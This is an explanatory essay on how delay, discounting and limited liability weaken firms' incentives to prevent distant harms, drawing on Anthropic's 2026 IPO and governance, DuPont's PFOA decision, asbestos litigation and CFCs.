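AI developers are very large examples of the kind Kaplan gives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), that price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, although it had made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The valuation was about 16 times a full year's revenue at that pace. An investor who wants 10 percent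 a year and receives no dividends needs those shares to be worth about $2.9 trillion in ten years. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with only $70 billion due within a year. Both the company and its investors are paying now for returns they expect later.

### Can investors be patient about gains and neglect losses?

Managers and investors can discount future losses too heavily even when their discount rates are consistent, because the gains belong to shareholders while many of the losses would fall on other people. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, and share prices cannot reflect some harms at all. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarked that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore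 that possibility.

More patient investors may even make matters worse. If investors lower their discount rate from 12 to 5 percent, the present value of $1 billion of profit in twenty years rises from $104 million to $377 million. If they expect the firm never to pay for the harm it causes, the lower rate makes the risky business more valuable to them but gives them no more reason to spend on prevention.

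Anthropic's S-1 prospectus contains unusually blunt warnings. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

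The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how much weight anyone gives those risks. Companies commonly list many risks, as the finance scholar Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and warnings help protect them against later shareholder lawsuits. US rules require companies to describe what makes their shares risky, but not to estimate how probable a harm is or when it might occur. Investors would need both estimates to discount the harm. The rules are also about risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

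Investors had these warnings for more than three weeks, and the shares still rose by more than 34 percent on the first day. Investors may have thought that a catastrophe was unlikely, that it was too far off to matter, or that others would bear the loss. We can't tell which from the share price, because each belief would have the same effect on it.

### Who can press an AI developer for quick results?

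Anthropic has tried to protect its managers from impatient shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

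Public shareholders therefore cannot vote the managers out or sell the company to a bidder without the managers' consent. That removes one reason a manager in Stein's model could care about today's share price. The possible need to raise money is another reason, and it remains. At the end of September, Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments against its $895 billion of commitments. Unless revenue grows fast enough to cover the difference, the company will have to raise more money, which is cheaper when its share price is high.

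Anthropic's founders also each hold roughly $20 billion in shares at the offer price, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They cannot sell for up to a year, and most other existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. These restrictions steady the share price after a listing, but they are far too short to tie anyone's wealth to a harm that takes five years to appear. That would require deferring pay for much longer.

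Freedom from shareholders does not guarantee more prevention either. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to weigh, so the people at risk cannot. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. But on listing day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a message that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would not bend to business pressure (reproduced in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If thezvi is right, Anthropic's rivals threaten that promise more than its shareholders' impatience does.

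OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, so investors have no public list of risks to compare with Anthropic's. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) linked the delay to worries about safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that the company could be ready to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026).

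Staying private for now may not make OpenAI more careful. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared the greenhouse gas emissions and environmental penalties of American firms in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Independent private firms polluted less than listed firms, but private firms backed by financial investors did not. OpenAI has such investors, so on this evidence, going public might change its incentives less than its new legal status would suggest.

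## How does delay help a firm avoid paying for harm?

Even a patient firm will neglect a distant harm if it does not expect to pay for it. Some firms avoid paying because they have too little money, and delay gives a firm more ways to do so.

### A firm can lose only what it owns

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot fully pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this affects prevention. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they lose everything in both cases. In the model of care, a judgment-proof firm therefore decides how much to spend on prevention based on the value of its assets instead of the size of the harm.

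Suppose that the chemical plant's $1 billion harm would happen immediately, and that prevention spending does not reduce what the firm could pay its victims (a simplification Shavell also made). A firm worth $1 billion spends $39.1 million on prevention, which is the right amount. A firm worth $100 million spends $16.1 million, and one worth $20 million or less spends nothing.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm worth $400 million would spend $30 million on prevention and still expect to lose $10 million, for a total of $40 million. If a court applying negligence instead requires $39.1 million of prevention, complying costs the firm slightly less. The firm then takes the right amount of care even though it could not pay for the harm.

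Limited assets also make dangerous businesses look more attractive than they are. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

Firms can also arrange to own very little. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes how the oil industry reacted to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the limits on liability for spills. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. A Texas oil trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, along with the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Most of those years came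 before the Act, so it cannot explain the whole rise. Oil spills do their damage at once, so firms don't need delay to make themselves judgment-proof.

A rich firm can avoid paying too, if nobody ever holds it liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, proposed distinguishing this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, because economists had used the two terms interchangeably. The two kinds of defendant have different incentives to prevent harm. Suppose a firm worth $100 million is certain to be sued over a $1 billion harm, while a very rich firm has a 10 percent chance of being sued. Both expect to pay $100 million if the harm occurs. If they could halve the harm, the rich firm would save $50 million and the small firm would save nothing. A court could correct the rich firm's incentives by multiplying damages by ten, but this would have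 no effect on the small firm.

### Ways out that open with time

Delay makes a firm more likely to run out of money and to escape a judgment. Many firms close for ordinary commercial reasons long before thirty years have passed. In other cases, the owners sell the plant and its equipment rather than the company itself, then wind up the company and keep the proceeds. The buyer usually does not take on the old liabilities. A firm that stays in business can pay out its profits every year, leaving little when victims sue. Creditors can sometimes recover payments a firm made to put money out of their reach, but usually only for a few years afterwards.

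Even if the firm still exists and can pay, the victims must prove that it caused their illness, and other possible causes accumulate as they age. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people in their sixties develop a certain cancer anyway, and the plant's waste raises the number to 15. The plant has caused a third of the cases. But in an ordinary civil claim, each victim must show that the plant *probably* caused their own illness, and a one-in-three chance is not enough, so the firm may pay for none of them. If the same five extra cases had appeared among people in their thirties, and only 2 in 1,000 of them would have developed the cancer anyway, the chance would have been five in seven and every victim might have won.

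The law may also bar a claim before the harm appears. A *statute of repose* sets a fixed deadline for lawsuits, counted from the act or sale. If the deadline is 15 years, the firm owes nothing for a harm that first appears in year 30, however good the evidence is.

We can add escape to the chemical example by multiplying the present value of the bill by the chance that the firm will pay it. Let s be the chance that the firm survives each year and q the chance that a court holds a surviving firm liable. For a harm H after T years,

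V = q × sᵀ × H / (1 + r)ᵀ

For the firm that discounts at 12 percent, V was $33 million when it was certain to pay. If the firm has a 2 percent chance of disappearing each year, its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so V falls to $18 million. The firm spends nothing on prevention when V is below $20 million, so it now spends nothing. If a surviving firm also has only a one-in-four chance of being held liable, V falls to $4.6 million, while the value to society is still $412 million.

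The table compares this firm with one that discounts at society's rate of 3 percent.

| The firm's prospects | V at 3% | Best spending at 3% | V at 12% | Best spending at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay | $412 million | $30.3 million | $33 million | $5.1 million |
| 2% yearly chance of disappearing | $225 million | $24.2 million | $18 million | zero |
| Also a one-in-four chance of being held liable if it survives | $56 million | $10.3 million | $4.6 million | zero |

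The chance of avoiding payment cuts the patient firm's spending on prevention by two-thirds, so lowering firms' discount rates would leave much of the problem in place. Discounting already eliminates most of the impatient firm's spending, and the chance of avoiding payment eliminates the rest.

Only part of this is due to delay. The effect of the firm's yearly risk of disappearing clearly is, because that risk would lower V by just 2 percent if the harm came after one year. It works much like adding 2 percentage points to the discount rate. The one-in-four chance of being held liable is an effect of delay only if victims would have had a better chance of winning if they could have sued sooner.

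### Could a fragile firm be too careful?

Randolph Beard argued in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that a firm close to insolvency may take as much care as society would want, or even more. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. If it spends a dollar on prevention, there is a 10 percent chance that the dollar would have gone to the victims anyway. The owners therefore give up only 90 cents on average, and the victims in effect pay the other 10.

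The firm would take too much care only if this saving outweighed its owners' indifference to harm beyond the firm's assets, which can happen if the assets nearly cover the harm. In the chemical example with an immediate harm, the chance of an accident at the best level of spending is only 1 percent, so the firm would take too much care only if it had between $990 million and $1 billion left after paying for prevention. The range is wider for accidents that are likely even when firms take proper care.

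Van 't Veld and colleagues replied that Beard's firm keeps money that victims can claim. If its managers served the shareholders, they would immediately pay out spare profits as dividends. Each dollar spent on prevention would then reduce dividends by a dollar, so the owners would bear its full cost and choose too little prevention, as Shavell said. Beard's result also requires the firm to fix its level of care for a period. The shorter the period, the smaller the chance of an accident within it, and the less the owners save.

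Beard's objection is therefore most convincing if something keeps the money in the firm, such as a loan agreement that restricts dividends. It can also hold if the firm buys prevention on credit and the lender's terms do not depend on how much prevention the firm buys. It is much less convincing for a harm thirty years away, because the owners could have taken the dollar out of the firm long before any victim had a claim to it.

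Shavell's comparison of legal rules depends on the related assumption that care is effort, which has a money equivalent but does not use up the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* found that when care costs actual money, a judgment-proof firm takes more care under strict liability than under negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking.

### Small firms in dangerous industries

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company called Life Sciences Products, which two of its former employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside. In 1975, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plant should be dismantled and assessed a fine of $3.8 million. Life Sciences never paid,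 because by then it was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, retold the case as an example of how a large firm can place a dangerous process in a company with nothing to lose. (Allied had also discharged Kepone illegally itself, so the arrangement did not put it beyond the reach of the law.)

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the US economy. They argued that firms have a strong reason to avoid paying for slow diseases because the damages are large, and many ways to avoid it because illness appears long after exposure. One way is to move the dangerous step of production into a separate small company. They found that between 1967 and 1980, as workers gained much stronger claims for occupational disease, small firms entered at a higher rate in industries where more workers came into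 contact with known or suspected carcinogens.

This is the most direct evidence on delayed harm and escape, but it leaves the motive uncertain. The study counted new small firms but did not track whether particular processes had moved out of large ones. Van ’t Veld and colleagues showed that small firms could multiply even if no large firm spun anything off. A small firm expects to go bankrupt rather than pay for a large accident, so it can charge less than a large rival that expects to pay. When liability rises, this advantage grows and attracts more small firms. In that case, firms still escape liability, but without a deliberate decision by a large firm. The 1970s also brought new federal agencies and rules for workplace safety and pollution. If these were easier on small firms, they could have produced the same pattern without any change in liability.

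A small company avoids paying for the harm only if it has closed or run out of money by the time the workers fall ill. For this reason, a later study, *The Effect of Latent Hazards on Firm Exit in Manufacturing Industries* (1998), examined firms leaving an industry rather than entering it.

Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability reduces toxic spills. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison did not show that these laws reduced spills, because states with worse spills were more likely to adopt them. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less serious. They also found signs that firms passed risky processes to smaller ones, but they had only state totals and could not observe any firm doing so. The abstract of a later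 version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. The evidence for spin-offs is therefore weaker than the Kepone story suggests.

### When the parent company stops paying

Large firms can also put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary cannot pay for the harm, its parent company usually does not have to. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used a court ruling to measure the effect of this protection.

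The US Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that have closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can take decades. Before 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In others, the government and victims of the pollution had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Parents' risk of having to pay fell sharply in the regions that had used those tests and changed little elsewhere.

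Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They controlled for differences between plants and for changes that affected a whole company or chemical in a given year. After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put about 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The increase was about 17 percent for plants with publicly traded parents.

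These plants became less likely to improve their equipment or processes in ways that reduce pollution, which suggests that their parents had cut back on prevention. They did not produce more goods, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor records of paying their bills, as we would expect if parents were relying on bankruptcy. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional economic boom is an unlikely explanation.

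The study's design cannot fully separate the firms' response from the government's. The EPA may have put less effort into pursuing failing subsidiaries once it could no longer collect from their parent companies, which would also have weakened the incentive to prevent pollution. The plants reported their own emissions, although the EPA audits them. More importantly for the question of delay, the ruling changed who would pay but not when. The study is good evidence that firms cut prevention when they expect to avoid a bill due far in the future, but it does not show how much less they would have cut if the bill had been due the next year.

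The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that one more layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This supports the same conclusion as the Bestfoods comparison but is weaker evidence, because companies may have other reasons to place polluting plants several layers down.

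### Firms that grow instead of hiding

*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) found that the average firm that discovered a large future liability added assets rather than getting rid of them. Firms therefore don't always try to escape paying for harm.

Gormley and Matsa studied what happened when the US government added a chemical to its official list of carcinogens. Workers who had already handled the chemical might fall ill and claim compensation many years later, but the firm's current cash flow hardly changed. They used a workplace survey from 1981–1983 to identify industries in which at least 7.5 percent of workers were exposed, then compared 2,209 affected firms with 8,373 unaffected firms in similar industries.

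After a listing, the affected firms' assets grew by about 10 percent more than those of the other firms. Among firms already at high risk of bankruptcy, the difference was 38 percent. At least half of the growth came from buying other companies, often large, cash-rich ones in unrelated businesses. The growth left more money for future victims. But shareholders seem to have disliked the purchases, since the buyers' share prices did worse than other acquirers' when the deals were announced. Gormley and Matsa suggested that managers were trying to keep their firms alive and stay in charge of them.

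Firms whose managers faced stronger outside pressure did not grow. Instead, they paid out more money to shareholders, as van 't Veld and colleagues' theory predicts. Managers who want to keep their jobs may therefore protect future victims better than managers who obey their shareholders.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of whether firms escape liability. It assigned exposure by industry, so it could not tell which firms had used the chemical. A listing can also prompt regulators to consider new rules, and some firms may have diversified because they expected those rules rather than lawsuits. The study did not measure prevention either. The workers had already been exposed, and as Gormley and Matsa noted, a firm cannot shed liability for past exposure by selling the plant. The results therefore show how firms prepare for liability they have already incurred, not how much they would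 have spent to avoid it.

### Insurance for the year of the claim

Insurance could in principle make up for a firm's short life. An insurer that will have to pay in thirty years has a reason to inspect the plant today and charge less if it is safe. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy such a policy. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay without insurance. Insurance can also reduce prevention if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is.

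Whether insurance covers a delayed harm also depends on the type of policy. An *occurrence* policy covers harm from events in the policy year, such as a worker's exposure to a chemical, even if the victim sues decades later. A *claims-made* policy covers only claims that victims make during the policy year. From the 1970s, insurers moved many kinds of liability, especially professional and environmental, to claims-made policies, though ordinary business policies often still cover occurrences. Gormley and Matsa noted that, in the period they studied, policies for large risks were often unavailable, and those on sale typically excluded losses that would appear much later.

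Insurers had good reasons for the change. With an occurrence policy, they must set a premium now for claims that depend on medicine, law and prices thirty years later, and they cannot raise it if they guess wrong. If an insurer expects awards to grow by 5 percent a year and they grow by 8 percent, a claim next year costs about 3 percent more than planned, but a claim in thirty years costs 2.3 times the planned amount. The mistake affects every similar policy at once, so selling more policies does not spread the risk. Insurers learned how expensive this could be from asbestos claims on decades-old policies. They also feared that the firms most eager to buy long cover would be those that knew of risks they had not disclosed.

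A claims-made policy removes most of the uncertainty because the insurer can set a new premium each year. It also removes most of the insurer's interest in slow harms. Suppose an insurer offers the chemical firm full occurrence cover for the $1 billion harm and discounts at 3 percent. To cover the expected claim, it needs $206 million if the firm spends nothing on prevention and $10 million if the firm spends $30.3 million, so it would charge a lower premium if the firm made its plant safer. Under a one-year claims-made policy, the expected claim from this harm is zero in both cases, since nobody will sue for thirty years. The insurer then has no reason to lower the premium for, or inspect, anything that affects only the distant harm.

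The firm could still consider the premiums it will face in year 30, or the possibility that no insurer will cover it by then. A solvent firm that expects to still be operating would therefore have good reason to spend on prevention now, but a firm that expects to have closed would not, and neither would its current insurer.

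## What happened in industries whose harms took decades to appear?

For six decades, DuPont released a toxic chemical into the air, soil and water around a factory in West Virginia, even though it was the kind of company we would expect to spend money on preventing a distant harm. It had been in business since 1802, was rich enough to pay for a great deal of damage, and did safety research that other firms admired.

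### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) draws on thousands of internal documents that came to light when victims sued to work out what the company knew.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that the chemical PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had eye or nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water near the factory, and some samples contained PFOA.

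That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide what to do about PFOA. They could stop using it, which would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. They could keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, which would cost $1 million to build and about $1 million a year to run. Or they could change nothing. They expected the company's lawyers and doctors to favour stopping, but they chose the last option, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

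According to an earlier version of Shapira and Zingales (2017), the memo of the meeting called the deciding issue "one of corporate image and of corporate liability". The executives were therefore thinking about what PFOA might later cost the company. The memo also recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, so they may not have believed they were choosing to make people ill.

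In the late 1990s, a family of farmers whose cattle had died sued DuPont, and their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a reference to PFOA in the company's papers. DuPont settled a larger suit over drinking water that followed and agreed to let independent scientists study the exposed population. In 2012, the scientists linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont stopped using the chemical in 2013. In 2017, 33 years after the 1984 meeting, it agreed to pay $670 million to settle the claims of about 3,500 people.

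### When did pollution pay?

Shapira and Zingales estimated that the pollution after 1984 did $369 million of harm, in present value at the time of the meeting. They counted only the six diseases, and only among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, where they expected 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. They valued a lost life at $3.6 million in 1984 prices and left out all damage to the environment. The incinerator had a present cost of $18.8 million. Even if the true harm was a tenth of their estimate, an incinerator that prevented most of it would have been worth building. (DuPont argued in court in 2017 that burning PFOA might have released another toxic chemical. But its own documents gave cost as a reason for rejecting the incinerator and included designs to prevent such a release.)

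For DuPont's shareholders, the incinerator was worth building only if it saved more than $18.8 million in expected penalties. The known payments were $0.2 million in 1997, about $473.5 million in 2005 and $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted them at 9.8 percent, the rate on US Treasury bills in 1984. In millions of dollars, that gives

0.2 / 1.098¹³ + 473.5 / 1.098²¹ + 670 / 1.098³³ ≈ 97

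which they rounded to $100 million. They summarised this by saying that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. That would imply a discount rate of only about 7 percent, because it puts all the payments in the last year. In fact, two-thirds of the present value comes from the 2005 payments.

Polluting was cheaper than incinerating if the executives put the chance of punishment, π, below about 19 percent (π × 100 < 18.8). The table shows how this threshold changes if DuPont pays sooner.

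| When DuPont pays | Value of the payments in 1984 | Pollution pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | $100 million | 19% |
| Ten years earlier | $255 million | 7.4% |
| $1 billion immediately | $1,000 million | 1.9% |
| Immediately, at 1984 prices | $540 million | 3.5% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with immediate payment, because prices more than doubled between 1984 and 2017, so a court in 1984 would have awarded fewer dollars for the same illness. In that row, delay raised the threshold about fivefold.

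The exact threshold depends on some debatable choices. The present cost of $18.8 million is roughly what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. If it had closed in 2013, when the use of PFOA ended, it would have cost about $15 million and the threshold would have been 15 percent. But Shapira and Zingales used a three-month interest rate for payments decades away. The ten-year rate was 13.5 percent, which would raise the threshold to about 25 percent.

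Polluting was profitable because the penalties were both distant and unlikely. Delay alone was not enough, because if the executives had been certain that DuPont would pay, even decades later, they would have saved $100 million by spending $18.8 million. The result does not require impatient managers either, since Shapira and Zingales discounted the penalties at a risk-free rate.

### How likely was punishment?

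No document records how likely executives thought it was that DuPont would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales argued that the executives' estimate must have been below 19 percent because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, took the farmers' case through a family connection. DuPont's staff wrote incriminating emails before they understood that courts could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to allow *medical monitoring* claims, which let people exposed to a hazard sue for the cost of health checks before they fall ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a study of about 65,000 people. If each event had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be 6.25 percent.

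This argument is weaker than it looks because it gives only the chance that DuPont would be caught in this particular way. Almost any sequence of events looks improbable when its steps are listed afterwards. If there were four independent ways to be caught, each with a 6.25 percent chance, the overall chance of being caught was about 23 percent. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted they had failed to report chemical risks. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Most companies with something to report had evidently expected not to be caught.

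The 2017 version by Shapira and Zingales also pointed to 3M, which had made the same chemical and had so far escaped heavy liability. 3M then agreed to pay $850 million to Minnesota in 2018 and $10.3 billion to public water systems in 2023. In November 2026 it agreed to pay another $7.35 billion over nine years to people who say they were made ill by PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA (FOX 9's *3M to pay $7.3 billion to settle 'forever chemical' claims*). These settlements cover many products and places, but they suggest that large producers could be caught in more than one way.

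DuPont's costs are still growing. In 2015 it moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours. In June 2026 Chemours accepted a $450 million settlement that covers the same West Virginia plant (CBS News, *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS*). The EPA based the civil penalty, $22.5 million of the total, on what Chemours could afford, so the judgment-proof problem has appeared here too (National Law Review, *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer*, 2026). Five cancer trials against DuPont over firefighting foam are due in 2027 (Field, *DuPont Cancer Bellwether Trials Scheduled In PFAS MDL*, 2026).

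Even settlements add delay, because companies can pay them over many years. In September 2026, Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another successor of the old DuPont, agreed to pay North Carolina and local bodies $455 million over fifteen years. Chemours owes half, or $227.5 million, but estimates the present value of its share at about $180 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemours, DuPont and Corteva Reach $455M PFAS Settlement with North Carolina*.

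Payments this late would hardly have mattered in 1984. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, another $1 billion paid in 2026 would have been worth about $20 million at the time of the meeting. It would have lowered the threshold from 19 to about 16 percent.

### Why regulators and reputation failed too

A company that expects to escape lawsuits may still fear regulators or bad publicity. Neither stopped DuPont.

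DuPont helped to shape the main US law on toxic chemicals, which dates from 1976. The law treated chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, as safe. The EPA could not demand tests without evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. Its own limit for PFOA in drinking water was 1 part per billion. After the farmers complained, a team appointed jointly by DuPont and the regulator raised the limit to 150. The state official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out. When the EPA penalised DuPont in 2005 for withholding information, the company paid $16.5 million, equal to one or two months of the profits that its managers had wanted to protect in 1984.

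Bad publicity came too late to hurt the people responsible. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage up to 2015 and found no article linking DuPont's business executives to PFOA, although a few mentioned the company's medical director. Nineteen of DuPont's 29 directors in 1984 had died or retired by the time the national press took up the story in 2003. Local newspapers might have covered the story sooner, but they relied on DuPont for advertising, and many of their readers relied on it for work. Other research suggests that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders rather than customers or investors.

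Lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage are each supposed to catch polluters that the others miss. Suppose each catches half of all polluters. If they work independently, only one polluter in eight escapes all three. But if all three depend on the same facts and the company hides those facts, they tend to fail together, and up to half of the polluters could escape. DuPont numbered the copies of one memo on PFOA so that it could collect and shred them. In a short summary, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales stressed that companies can lengthen the delay themselves by hiding facts. After the PFOA problem became public, DuPont took about sixteen more years to pay the largest settlement, partly because it filed many motions and appeals.

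### What one case cannot show

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender. They reasoned that if a respected company with a long history made this choice, the usual theories of deterrence must be missing something. The case is a fair reason to doubt that a good reputation guarantees prevention, but it does not show how often companies behave this way. A firm that built an incinerator in 1984 would have left no scandal to study, and neither would a firm that polluted and was never caught. We therefore cannot tell whether the famous cases make such behavior seem more common or less common than it is.

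The case also cannot prove why the executives chose as they did. Polluting could have been a good bet for shareholders by this calculation, but nobody has found a document in which DuPont made that calculation. The executives may have thought too little about the bill, or believed the reassuring sentence in their memo. To show that delay changed the decision, we would need to compare similar firms that faced the same penalty at different dates.

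### Asbestos

The asbestos industry went even longer before it had to pay for the harm it caused. Manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral, into insulation, brake linings and building materials. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure.

Producers had early warnings about asbestosis. In 1930, a British government report found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers examined. In 1935, the president of the American producer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the country's largest producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Good evidence on cancer came later, with major studies of lung cancer in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960. Johns-Manville began putting warnings on its insulation in 1964.

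Johns-Manville's own employees could usually claim only limited workers' compensation. The men who installed its asbestos insulation worked for other companies, and they had little chance of winning a suit against Johns-Manville until the law on dangerous products changed. The turning point was a federal appeals court's 1973 decision in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. By August 1982, Johns-Manville's parent company faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. It filed for bankruptcy although its ordinary business could still pay its debts.

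A trust took over the claims in 1988 and soon ran short of money. In 1995 it began paying only 10 percent of the value it assigned to each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 percent. Stephen Carroll and colleagues found in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study for the research institute RAND, that about 730,000 people in the United States had made claims across the whole industry by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which claimants kept about 42 percent. The rest went to legal costs on both sides.

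An asbestos producer that discounted at 5 percent in 1935 would have valued a dollar due in 1982 at 10 cents. But delay was not the only thing that protected producers, because installers in 1935 would have had little chance of winning in court even if they had fallen ill at once. The law became much harsher on manufacturers while the disease developed. The law on medical monitoring also changed to DuPont's disadvantage. A company may disappear before the harm from a long-lived hazard appears, but courts may also change the rules in that time, so the company cannot know which rules will apply when it releases the hazard.

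### Why did DuPont give up CFCs?

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The gases last for decades, and skin cancer can take decades more to develop. No patient could show which company's gas had caused a tumour, so the producers had almost no reason to fear lawsuits. If expected liability were all that mattered, they would have spent nothing on prevention.

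Yet DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out. Six months earlier, governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut consumption by half. DuPont's chief executive at the time was Richard Heckert, who had been vice-chairman when the company made its PFOA decision in 1984. (Shapira and Zingales found no sign that directors took part in that decision.)

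DuPont's spending on alternatives to CFCs rose and fell with the threat of regulation. After the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, DuPont worked on substitutes, but it cut back that research around 1980, when further rules began to look unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, when new rules looked likely. CFC producers fought regulation for more than a decade, and in early March 1988 Heckert was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. This history is useful because it follows one company and one kind of chemical over time, and the harm was decades away throughout.

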